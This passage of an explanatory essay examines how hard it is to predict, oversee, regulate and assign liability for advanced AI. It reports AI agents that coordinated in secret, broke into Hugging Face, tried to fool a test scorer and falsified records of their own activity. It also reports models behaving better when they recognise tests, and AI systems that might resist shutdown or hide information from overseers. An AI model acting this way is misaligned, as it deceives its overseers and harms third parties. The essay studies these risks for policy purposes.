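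The experiments also mostly used tasks with a clear right answer, so what the developers wanted differed little from what the score rewarded. Where the two differ greatly, Hägele and colleagues expect bias to dominate as systems improve, meaning that a more capable system would pursue the wrong target more consistently.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, when some of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI to study how the agents had behaved and why.

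OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 took part in the attack.

The agents apparently wanted to pass the test without doing the tasks. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes the test's creators hadn't noticed. The agents soon found a way to work out the correct final answer to any task, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so hoping to find out how the scorer worked.

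The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so they could have passed without the attack by submitting the answers they already had. The attack took considerable skill, but it also depended on a factual error and an unintended goal, so no single source of surprise fully explains it.

Someone who knew that each agent was trying to pass its own test would still have predicted several of the agents' decisions wrongly. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail, because the results would help the others. Many recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been using the shared message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. The discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum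 LessWrong quotes one agent that refused because it thought the activity was malicious.

The incident surprised its investigators too. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she got wrong before joining METR's investigation. For example, she had expected a few agents that had escaped separately, and had assumed they wanted to steal the answers. Fortune (2026) had also reported in late July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. This first guess at the agents' goal was wrong, even though everyone could see what they had done. To correct it, the investigators needed six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

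The scale of the incident was more surprising than the type of behavior. METR notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. OpenAI could hardly have predicted that 700 agents would attack Hugging Face in the second week of July, but it had much better grounds for expecting that some agents would escape and cause trouble somewhere.

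The incident also differs from a game against Deep Blue, where an observer can predict the winner. An observer who expected these agents to succeed would have been wrong, because they hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer by the end of the period that METR studied. It makes sense to be confident about the outcome when a system is much stronger than its opposition. When agents are strong enough to do damage but not strong enough to succeed, both their actions and the outcome can be hard to predict.

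This incident is limited evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. It was one incident at one company, and OpenAI attributes it mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards, so it doesn't show how often other systems would behave this way. The agents that took part were also a small minority of those OpenAI had started, and many of them had impossible tasks. METR's account is limited too, because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records and OpenAI could remove confidential details, although METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

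The effect of many agents working together is the finding most likely to carry over to superintelligence. A company that tested these agents one at a time might have found that each would occasionally look for a way to cheat, but it would have learned little about what hundreds of them would do after they began sharing discoveries and assigning tasks. The same problem would arise with the million copies of one AI program in the earlier example of a collective superintelligence.

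People disagree about what the agents' behaviour implies. Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover, which would begin with agents taking over the AI company. She also thinks agents will probably be able to establish a hidden presence inside such a company within six months. A reader of her post suggested more simply that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task, and that communicating and hiding information were useful ways to do it. This explanation fits METR's evidence about motive better, and is also what we would expect from Omohundro's argument about the chess robot.

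### Can developers forecast what a new model will do?

Developers can predict a new model's average performance fairly well. During training they measure its loss, which is roughly how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls smoothly in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and α is a constant. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated α at about 0.076, so a model ten times larger would have a loss about 16% lower. Before training a larger model, a company can use trends like this to decide whether it is worth the money.

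But the company can't tell from a 16% lower loss whether the model will be able to do arithmetic. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic illustrated this gap with examples including the GPT-3 family of language models. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters solved under 1% of three-digit additions. The 13-billion-parameter version solved 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter version solved 80%. Someone who had seen only the smaller models would have had little reason to expect the jump to 80%.

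Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued a year later, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a three-digit answer counts only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 20% of the time will solve 0.8% of the problems. At 50% per digit it will solve 12.5%, and at 93% about 80%, so the score rises sharply even though accuracy on each digit improves steadily.

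This explains many of the jumps, and it lets developers see an improvement coming by tracking the accuracy of single digits. The jumps still matter. An accountant needs the whole sum to be right, so for the accountant the software did go from useless to useful between two versions. Developers also have to know which skill to track, and the most worrying surprises involve skills that nobody thought to test.

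More recent results are mixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, reviewed earlier attempts to predict scores on particular tasks and found that performance followed the expected simple trend in only 39% of cases. Govind Pimpale and colleagues published a forecast in February 2025 that the best AI agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software faults, by the start of 2026. The best scores at that time were a little over 80%, so the forecast was fairly good.

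Hägele and colleagues' 2026 experiments show the same contrast within one set of models. The Qwen3 models' total error fell steadily with size, but how the mix of bias and variance changed depended on the difficulty of the question. A developer could have forecast a larger model's error rate much more confidently than the kind of errors it would make.

None of these methods forecasts what a system will try to do. Someone could have predicted the agents' scores on ExploitGym perfectly without foreseeing that Hugging Face would be involved. For a superintelligence, even forecasts of ability would be harder to check, because the trends come from tests that people know how to mark. Developers might correctly predict that the next system will be much better on average and still not know which new things it can do.

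### Models that recognize a test

Testers can learn how a system tends to behave by putting it in a realistic situation and watching. This works less well if the system can tell that the situation is a test, an ability known as evaluation awareness.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They used 1,000 prompts and conversation transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one example of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. People did better, scoring 0.92.

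A model can also act differently when it recognizes a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, an experiment conducted with OpenAI. The researchers looked for "covert actions", such as withholding relevant information or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then trained the models to reason about rules against such behaviour before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% of tests to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

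This apparent thirtyfold improvement may come partly from models behaving better when they think someone is checking. Their written reasoning often showed that they knew they were being tested for alignment, and the researchers found evidence that this knowledge itself reduced covert actions, while a lack of it increased them. The experiment can't establish how much of the improvement would persist in ordinary use.

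Anthropic had a similar difficulty the same month with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about 13% of its conversations with an automated testing system, the model wrote that it might be in a test. The suspicion could have been present more often without appearing in what it wrote. When researchers weakened the internal patterns that represented this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests.

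A made-up example shows how much this can distort a test. Suppose a system misbehaves 10% of the time in real use and in tests it doesn't recognize, but only 0.1% of the time in tests it does recognize. If it recognizes nine tests out of ten, the testers will see misbehaviour in about 1.1% of their tests, roughly a ninth of the true rate. If it recognizes 99 out of 100, they will see misbehaviour in only about 0.2%, even though the system behaves just as badly in real use.

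The agents in the Hugging Face incident knew they were being evaluated and misbehaved anyway. They paid attention to what they thought the scorer would examine. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its records were clearly interested in altering the evidence of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained some falsified activity, all of it on a small scale as far as the investigators could see. In the cases METR examined, the agents wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not people. They did not alter their written reasoning, although a scorer with full access could have read it, and the investigators used it to learn what the agents had been trying to do.

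Investigators may not be able to rely on this with a superintelligence. A more capable system could be better at working out which records people read, and testers would find it hard to stage some of the most important situations convincingly. For instance, they would struggle to make a system believe it controls a national power grid without actually giving it control.

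## Why does unpredictability make delegation and regulation harder?

Somebody has to decide whether to let a system control a power grid, even if testers can't be sure how it will behave once it does. People make similar decisions about other people all the time. A patient can't say what the surgeon will do in the third hour of an operation, and shareholders don't know what the chief executive will decide next month. The institutions that make this workable can cope with unpredictable experts because they mostly judge decisions afterward. They have much more trouble when nobody can tell whether an expert's decisions were good.

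### The principal-agent problem

Economists call the person who hands over a decision the principal, and whoever makes it the agent, which can be a person or an AI. The principal-agent problem is that the agent usually knows more than the principal and may want something different. A mechanic, for example, knows whether a car needs a new gearbox, and earns more by replacing it.

The legal scholar Kolt applied this theory to AI in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). In one of his examples, a user tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000. The user doesn't specify which tactics are acceptable, when the agent should check in, or whether it may hire other agents to help.

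Principals try to choose a good agent, monitor its work, reward good work, punish bad work and, if all else fails, replace the agent. All of this requires knowing what the agent did and whether it was right. Kolt quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow on why that knowledge is never complete. Principals hire an agent for specialized knowledge they lack, so they can't fully check its work.

Employers choose candidates partly by their credentials. A degree is informative if it is much harder for a weak candidate to get than for a strong one, because weak candidates then don't bother. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) suggest that an AI system's willingness to ask for human input might similarly be evidence of good goals, because a system whose goals match ours loses little when a person overrules it, while a system with different goals loses a lot.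 But they note that a badly aligned system could ask often about matters where it has little to lose and act without asking on the rest.

Rewards cause trouble when only part of a job is easy to measure. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores will get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Developers can make the same mistake by rewarding an AI system only for what they can measure. They also can't motivate it with a bonus, because robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize", as two legal scholars quoted by Kolt put it. A system built to seek money for itself would have a reason to favour itself over its user, which is the conflict of interest that rewards are supposed to prevent.

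Monitoring an agent is hard when it works at superhuman speed, and people may struggle to supervise a system chosen because it outperforms them. Kolt discusses using other AI systems as monitors. These could keep up, but they may have the same faults as the systems they monitor, and people who trust them will probably check less themselves. Replacing an agent can also be harder than dismissing a bad bookkeeper. Switching off a system that runs a payments network would stop the payments, and the system might resist.

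### When does a penalty deter?

A penalty deters a self-interested agent if

p × F > g

where p is the probability that the overseer catches the misbehaviour, F is the penalty and g is the agent's gain. Suppose a builder can save $2 million by using cheap cement, and the fine is $10 million. The fine deters the builder if inspectors catch more than one cheat in five. If they catch only one in ten, the fine has to exceed $20 million.

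This assumes that inspectors never punish the innocent, which is reasonable for cement because they can test it in a laboratory. It is less reasonable for decisions that look strange to the overseer, since some strange decisions are excellent. Let f be the probability that the overseer punishes a good but unusual decision. An agent choosing between a good unusual decision and a bad one that looks similar now risks a penalty either way, so the penalty deters only if

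(p − f) × F > g

Suppose the penalty is $10 million, an agent gains $2 million by misbehaving, and the overseer has a 50% chance of catching a bad decision. If the overseer never punishes good decisions, misbehaving carries an expected penalty of $5 million, which is enough to deter the agent. If the overseer also punishes 40% of good decisions, misbehaving raises the expected penalty by only $1 million, from $4 million to $5 million, so the agent does better by misbehaving. An overseer who can't tell good decisions from bad ones will punish both equally often, so misbehaving adds nothing to the expected penalty and no penalty is large enough to deter it.

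An agent may also be able to make a conventional decision that nobody would punish. At the same rates, misbehaving would lose the agent $3 million on average. A good unusual decision would cost it $4 million in expected penalties, so it would make the conventional decision unless the unusual one gained it more than that. The penalty would prevent misbehaviour, but also the good unusual decisions that made the agent worth employing.

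The formula fails completely if the agent doesn't mind the penalty. F measures the loss as the agent values it, so a $10 million fine on a system that cares nothing for money has an F of zero, and the same goes for prison or disgrace. Companies can't go to prison either, yet fines work on them because their owners and managers care about money. A fine on the developer could therefore encourage careful design. But the developer can respond only by controlling the system better or by keeping it off the market, and the first may be beyond it. (Who should pay for harm that nobody could have foreseen is a separate question.)

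Instead of punishing a system that behaves badly, developers can retrain it. Retraining changes the system directly, so it works even if punishment wouldn't deter the system. But the developers have to recognize the bad behaviour first, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a strategic system might withhold information to stop people from rewriting its goals.

Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong fault in AI agents, which tend to do harm through incompetence rather than disloyalty. For example, offering a bonus wouldn't help an AI customer-service agent that gives the wrong refund policy because the situation is new to it. A superintelligence would by definition be competent in nearly every field, so a larger share of its harmful decisions would come from unintended goals.

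### Contracts that can't cover everything

A principal who can't judge decisions afterwards could try to settle them beforehand. A complete contract would state what the agent must do in every possible situation, but nobody can write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an order for 100 pounds of peas, to be delivered next Tuesday for $200. This seemingly complete order doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. People leave such gaps because they don't think of everything, drafting takes time, and a court can't verify some of the facts that would matter.

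The goals that developers give AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the boat went in circles hitting targets and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such gaps are routine and largely unavoidable.

Human agents fill most gaps in their contracts sensibly. Suppose a worker is paid for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase is in the way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks round it because if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. The comparison dates from 2018, and a current language model could easily explain why breaking the vase is wrong. But knowing the norm isn't enough, since many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident recognized that the attack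 was unethical and joined in anyway.

Someone also needs the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Economists call this right residual control. If a lease doesn't mention solar panels, for example, the landlord usually decides whether to install them, because that right comes with owning the house. In the standard theory, residual control should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract have the greater effect on joint profit. If a manager's judgement has the greatest effect, the simplest solution may be to sell the manager the firm.

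Applying this rule mechanically to a superintelligence would give it control of almost everything, since its decisions would matter most. But selling the firm to the manager works because the manager then keeps the profit and wants it to be large. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's account, the equivalent for an AI system is to give it the true human values, which requires solving the alignment problem. Until somebody does, there is a good case for leaving residual control with people, even if they use it less skillfully. They would lose some efficiency but could still correct a mistake about the system's goal.

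The right to decide gives people little control if they lack the information to use it. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to impose a choice, from real authority, the ability to do so in practice. Suppose a pension fund's trustees can veto any investment that an AI system proposes. If they can't evaluate the proposals and approve 500 in a row, the system has real authority over the fund, even though the trustees still have formal authority. The trustees could use an off switch without understanding the system's investments, but they would still need some way of knowing when to use it.

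### Human approval

Regulators have to govern a company that in turn governs the system, and they usually have less information than the company does. One common response is to put a person in charge of the system, as the EU's AI Act does for "high-risk" systems such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits and detect unexpected performance. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, they must also be able to stop the system or override its decision.

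The EU has postponed these rules until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems inside other products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific requirements, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

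Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision. The main exception is biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. As *EU AI Act human oversight* explains, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, apart from some uses in policing and border control. If each checker accepts 5% of false matches, and their errors are independent, only 0.25% will get past both. This works because the checkers can compare the faces themselves. But if neither can evaluate a superintelligence's plan for restructuring a bank, the second checker adds little, because both will probably accept the same misleading argument.

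When bad decisions are rare, an overseer who can judge decisions only roughly may block more good ones than bad. Suppose a system makes 1,000 unusual decisions, 10 of them bad, and a reviewer blocks 80% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. The reviewer will block 8 bad decisions and 198 good ones, so about 96% of the vetoes will be mistakes. The reviewer's employer will notice the lost profit more readily than the harm that didn't happen, and will probably press the reviewer to approve more.

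In that situation, relying on the machine is partly a reasonable response to the reviewer's record, and a warning about automation bias won't change that record. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes a related criticism, that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias.

### Tests that trigger safeguards

Developers can also test a system before release and add safeguards if it turns out to be capable of something dangerous. This is often called an "if-then" commitment. For instance, if a model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon, its developer restricts who can use it. The advantage is that testers don't need to predict what the system will try to do, because a system that can't design a pathogen won't design one, whatever its goals are.

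The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to publish a safety framework from January 2028. The framework must describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they apply as a result. The Act addresses incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. It covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

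The Act limits "catastrophic risk" to risks that are "foreseeable and material". This definition excludes dangers that nobody could have foreseen, even though unpredictable systems make such dangers more likely.

Thresholds work only if people can list the dangerous abilities and tests can reveal them. Listing abilities that involve known weapons is fairly easy, but listing strategies that nobody would think of is much harder. Tests can also miss rare failures. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. At a rate just under that, a million uses would produce almost 3,000 failures.

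Even this calculation assumes that the model behaves in use as it did in the tests. Evaluation awareness makes that assumption doubtful, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* also warns. A comment AAP carried on the same report calls the world's risk-management frameworks "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks.

A system that met Bostrom's definition would probably cross every threshold that anyone had set. The tests would then show only that its developer could no longer assume it was unable to do harm. Safety would depend entirely on safeguards designed by people less capable than the system.

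### Outside audits

SB 315 also makes Illinois the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the requirement starts on January 1, 2028 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that build the most computation-heavy models. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. Each year the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and on the quality of its internal controls.

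This audit examines the company, not the system's decisions. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that it checks whether companies follow their own standards, so a developer could pass by following a weak framework. Financial auditors, by contrast, check a company's books against accounting rules that other people wrote. New York dropped a similar audit requirement from its own law after months of negotiations and heavy industry influence.

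Such an audit is based on the assumption that good procedures lead to a safe system. That is well founded for airliners, because engineers have learned from decades of accidents which procedures matter, but nobody has comparable experience with superintelligence. Audits are still useful against the more ordinary danger that a company knows about a problem and does nothing, as OpenAI did with some of the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. An auditor who asked what the company had done about each warning might have helped without having to predict what the agents would do.

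The fines are low by the standard of the deterrence formula, capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If the state has a 50% chance of discovering a first violation, the expected fine is at most $500,000, or 0.1% of the annual revenue of the smallest developers covered. Even if discovery were certain, the fine alone wouldn't deter a developer that could save $5 million by skipping safety work. Bad publicity might cost the developer more, so the duty to publish a summary of the audit may matter more than the fine.

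### The evidence dilemma

For all these rules, a government has to decide how much evidence it needs before it acts. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this the "evidence dilemma". The report describes AI systems that are improving fast, while "evidence on their risks is slow to emerge". Governments commissioned the report at a summit at Bletchley in the UK, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. According to One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma*, governments can't always wait for perfect evidence, but acting without enough of it carries its own risks.

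Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion and would prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. The rule is worth the money if the disaster is more than 1% likely. If informed estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, some experts will consider the rule a waste and others a bargain, even though both groups have done the arithmetic correctly.

With most products, a government can learn about the risks from small accidents before it regulates. This works less well for superintelligence, because the most informative evidence would be the system's own behaviour, which nobody can observe until the system exists. Laws also take effect slowly compared with the pace of the technology. Illinois's audits will begin almost 18 months after the governor signed the Act, and the state's first summary of reported incidents isn't due until January 2029. AI systems took only 14 months to outgrow the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

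Some rules reduce the dilemma by producing evidence. SB 315 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. If-then commitments instead delay expensive safeguards until test results justify them. Both approaches help little if no clear evidence appears before a disaster.

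### Don't we already trust people we can't predict?

We trust surgeons, fund managers and central bankers even though few of us could predict their decisions, so a sceptic could reply that this argument would rule them out too. We trust them for several reasons, which vary in strength from job to job.

| Support | Surgeon | Fund manager | Central banker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track record | Many similar operations | Yearly returns, in which luck can hide skill | Few comparable crises |
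| Shared human motives | Knows what pain is like | Knows what it would mean to lose one's savings | Lives in the same economy |
| Sanctions | Lawsuits, loss of licence | Lost fees, prison for fraud | Mostly reputation |
| Dismissal | The hospital can suspend a surgeon at once | Clients can withdraw their money | Difficult by design |

Central bankers are the sceptic's best example, because governments deliberately make them hard to punish or remove. The president of the European Central Bank serves a single eight-year term, and only the EU's Court of Justice can remove the president early. But the job is narrow, because the bank's main task is to keep prices stable, and anyone can look up the inflation rate.

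Judging by track record would work fairly well for AI, and an AI system's record might even be more informative than a person's. A surgeon performs perhaps a few hundred operations a year, whereas a hospital could compare an AI system's advice with the results of a million past cases. But the method suits tasks that are repeated often and produce results quickly, and it can be slow for others, such as fund management. If a manager beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, and that margin typically varies by 6 points from year to year, it takes about 36 years of returns to be reasonably sure that she isn't just lucky. A superintelligence might make its most important decisions only once, and each new version would start without a record of its own.

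People take shared motives for granted. Patients, for example, don't ask surgeons to promise in writing that they won't remove a healthy kidney out of curiosity. A superintelligence that had learned from human writing would understand why patients object to this, but it might not care. Sanctions would affect only the company, not the system itself. Dismissal would work only if the off switch worked and people could manage without the system, which gets harder as they hand over more of their work.

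The sceptic's examples also depend on experts having peers who can judge their work. Other surgeons can judge an operation when the patient can't, and they help decide who keeps a licence. No person could judge a superintelligence in this way. Other AI systems might, but Kolt warns that AI agents may collude.

Copies of one AI system may also all make the same mistake at once. If each of a thousand surgeons has an independent 1% chance of making a bad decision in some rare situation, they will make about ten bad decisions between them. If a thousand copies of an AI system with the same 1% chance all decide the same way, there is a 1% chance of a thousand bad decisions. The average is the same, but a health service can cope with ten mistakes much more easily than with a thousand.

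So the sceptic is right that unpredictability alone isn't a good reason to refuse to delegate. The comparison makes a decent case for giving AI systems narrow, repeated tasks whose results people can check, but a much weaker one for handing over broad powers that people can't easily take back.

### Resilience in place of prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rather prepare society to withstand failures than try to predict them. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, presents what they consider the median outcome, in which AI's effects unfold over decades and control stays mainly with people and organizations. Because they can't be certain of this outcome, they want policy to reduce uncertainty and improve resilience, the ability to limit the damage from a failure and recover from it.

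Resilience requires much less foresight than approving a system's decisions does. A bank that phones the customer before any transfer above $100,000 limits its losses whether the thief is a person or an AI agent. A hospital that can run on paper for a week doesn't need to predict what will bring down its computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that drastic measures adopted because superintelligence would be hard to control would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. For example, if governments let only a few companies build advanced AI, those companies would gain a lot of power, and a flaw in one system could affect everyone who relied on it. In a talk with the same title as the essay, Narayanan said that preparation for catastrophic risks was "on track", although there was work to do. A review in Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend new work, points out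 that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws about present harms such as deepfakes, so it is not a case against AI regulation in general.

The main objection to relying on resilience is that it works only if people survive the failure and are still in charge afterwards. The bank's limit is useless if an agent can change it, imitate the customer on the phone or take $99,000 from each of 10,000 accounts, a total of $990 million. A system much better than people at finding gaps would look for ones like these. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also challenges the reasoning in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. It argues that AI is not necessarily normal even if its effects arrive gradually at first, and that controlling it may well require technical breakthroughs. It still accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, because defences need to improve as fast as attacks do.

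Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a system can exploit those gaps only if people give it enough access and power. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether great ability would bring great power, which can't be settled by studying existing systems. Each side can cite the Hugging Face attack as evidence. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them, but investigators could still work out what had happened, and people remained in charge throughout.

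Backups and transfer limits are worth having on either view because they also protect against ordinary criminals. They help less with the decision about the power grid. A country can prepare for a blackout of a few days, but its recovery plan will depend on engineers getting back into the control room. If the system running the grid was keeping them out, they would have to regain access before they could start restoring power.

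## Who pays when nobody could have foreseen the harm?

If an AI system blacked out a country, hospitals, factories and families would want compensation for their losses. The system couldn't pay them, because the law doesn't treat software as a person who can own money or be sued. They would have to claim against the company that built the system or the company that used it, and both would probably argue that nobody could have predicted what it did.

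### Negligence and the Hand formula

In most accident cases in the US and Britain, the victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner is negligent for skipping a precaution if

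B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If an attendant costs $500 and prevents a 1% chance of $100,000 in damage, the expected loss is $1,000 and the owner should pay for the attendant.

When nobody knows P, the formula can't be used to decide whether a developer should spend $20 million a year on extra safeguards that would prevent a $10 billion loss.

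| Annual probability of the loss | Expected loss per year | Must the developer pay for the safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | No |
| 1 in 100 | $100 million | Yes |

The answer changes at a probability of 1 in 500. A court would then face the same evidence dilemma as a government, because neither side's expert would have accident statistics to prove the other wrong.

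Juries rarely do this arithmetic. They can instead compare the developer's safeguards with those of its competitors, but Hand had already limited that defence in 1932. The case involved tugboats that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs had them, but Hand held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer therefore can't avoid liability just by showing that its rivals skip the same safeguards, though the jury still needs some idea of how likely the harm was.

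### Can a company that published warnings call the harm unforeseeable?

Foreseeability is the legal test of whether a reasonable person could have anticipated the kind of harm that occurred, even if not the exact events that led to it. In a British case from 1963, Post Office workers had left an open manhole unattended, surrounded by paraffin lamps. Two boys went exploring with one of the lamps, which fell into the hole and caused an explosion that badly burned one of them. Nobody would have expected an explosion, but the Post Office still had to pay because it was obvious that a lamp might burn a child.

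Two years earlier, judges in London had decided an Australian case the other way. A ship had spilled oil in Sydney Harbour, sparks from welding set the oil alight, and the fire damaged a wharf. The court accepted that the ship's operators could have foreseen oil fouling the wharf, but not oil burning on water, so they didn't have to pay for the fire damage.

The result therefore depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the harm. Before July 2026, hardly anyone would have predicted that 700 AI agents would attack Hugging Face to find out how a test was scored. It is much easier to foresee that AI agents might break into another company's computers, and developers have now published that risk themselves. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic has told investors its models might gain access to third-party systems, resist shutdown or try blackmail.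 Anthropic would find it hard to argue in court later that such a break-in was unforeseeable.

Plaintiffs already argue that harm from ordinary chatbots was foreseeable. Allan Brooks, a Canadian who is suing OpenAI, alleges that the company designed ChatGPT to be addictive and sycophantic while knowing that some users would suffer psychosis. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) calls what happened to him the predictable result of those choices, not an "unforeseen edge case".

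General warnings help a victim less when the harm is completely new. A warning that AI could be catastrophic doesn't make every later injury foreseeable, or "foreseeable" would mean nothing. If a superintelligence caused harm by a mechanism that people couldn't have recognized even on seeing it, like an air conditioner in the 11th century, the developer's lawyers would compare the harm to the burning oil.

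Using warnings as evidence also gives companies a reason to publish fewer of them. Courts limit this problem by considering what a reasonable developer would have known, so a company gains less by refusing to look for risks. US courts generally won't let a victim use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, because that would discourage repairs, but they have no similar rule for warnings made before the accident.

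California law prevents a company that developed an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, people who carry on an abnormally dangerous activity must pay for the harm it causes even if they were careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of rubble from dynamite that strikes a person and a pet tiger that bites off a neighbour's hand. He would treat frontier AI development in much the same way.

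Under strict liability, a court doesn't need to estimate P, the probability of harm, because the developer pays whether or not it should have bought the safeguards. The developer still has to estimate P to decide which safeguards are worth buying, but it knows the system better than a jury does, and it will lose money if its estimate is too low.

Foreseeability still plays some part in strict liability for dangerous activities. US courts generally ask whether an activity carries a foreseeable and serious risk even when people do it carefully, and whether it is uncommon. Driving kills many people but is too common to qualify. Only a few companies train frontier models, while millions of people use them, so the rule fits developers better than it fits their customers.

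The usual objection to strict liability is that it can drive useful products off the market, because the developer pays for all the harm but keeps only part of the benefit. Suppose a system produces $5 billion in benefits, of which its developer keeps $800 million, and does $1 billion of harm to bystanders. The developer would lose $200 million, so it would withdraw the system, and society would lose a net benefit of $4 billion. The developer could raise its prices instead, but not if most of the benefit went to people who weren't its customers.

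A more serious difficulty is that a company can't pay more than it has. Imagine a developer worth $100 billion whose system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected payment is at most $100 million, because it would go bankrupt after paying $100 billion. Even under strict liability, it would have a financial reason to spend only about 1% as much on prevention as the risk would justify.

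### Punishing near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. To make developers pay while they are still solvent, he proposes punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's actual loss, in smaller cases that could have gone much worse.

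For example, an AI agent might disrupt a port and cause $100 million of damage. If the same failure had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the developer could have paid almost none of that, the expected uncompensated harm was about $1 billion. The court would add roughly that amount to the $100 million.

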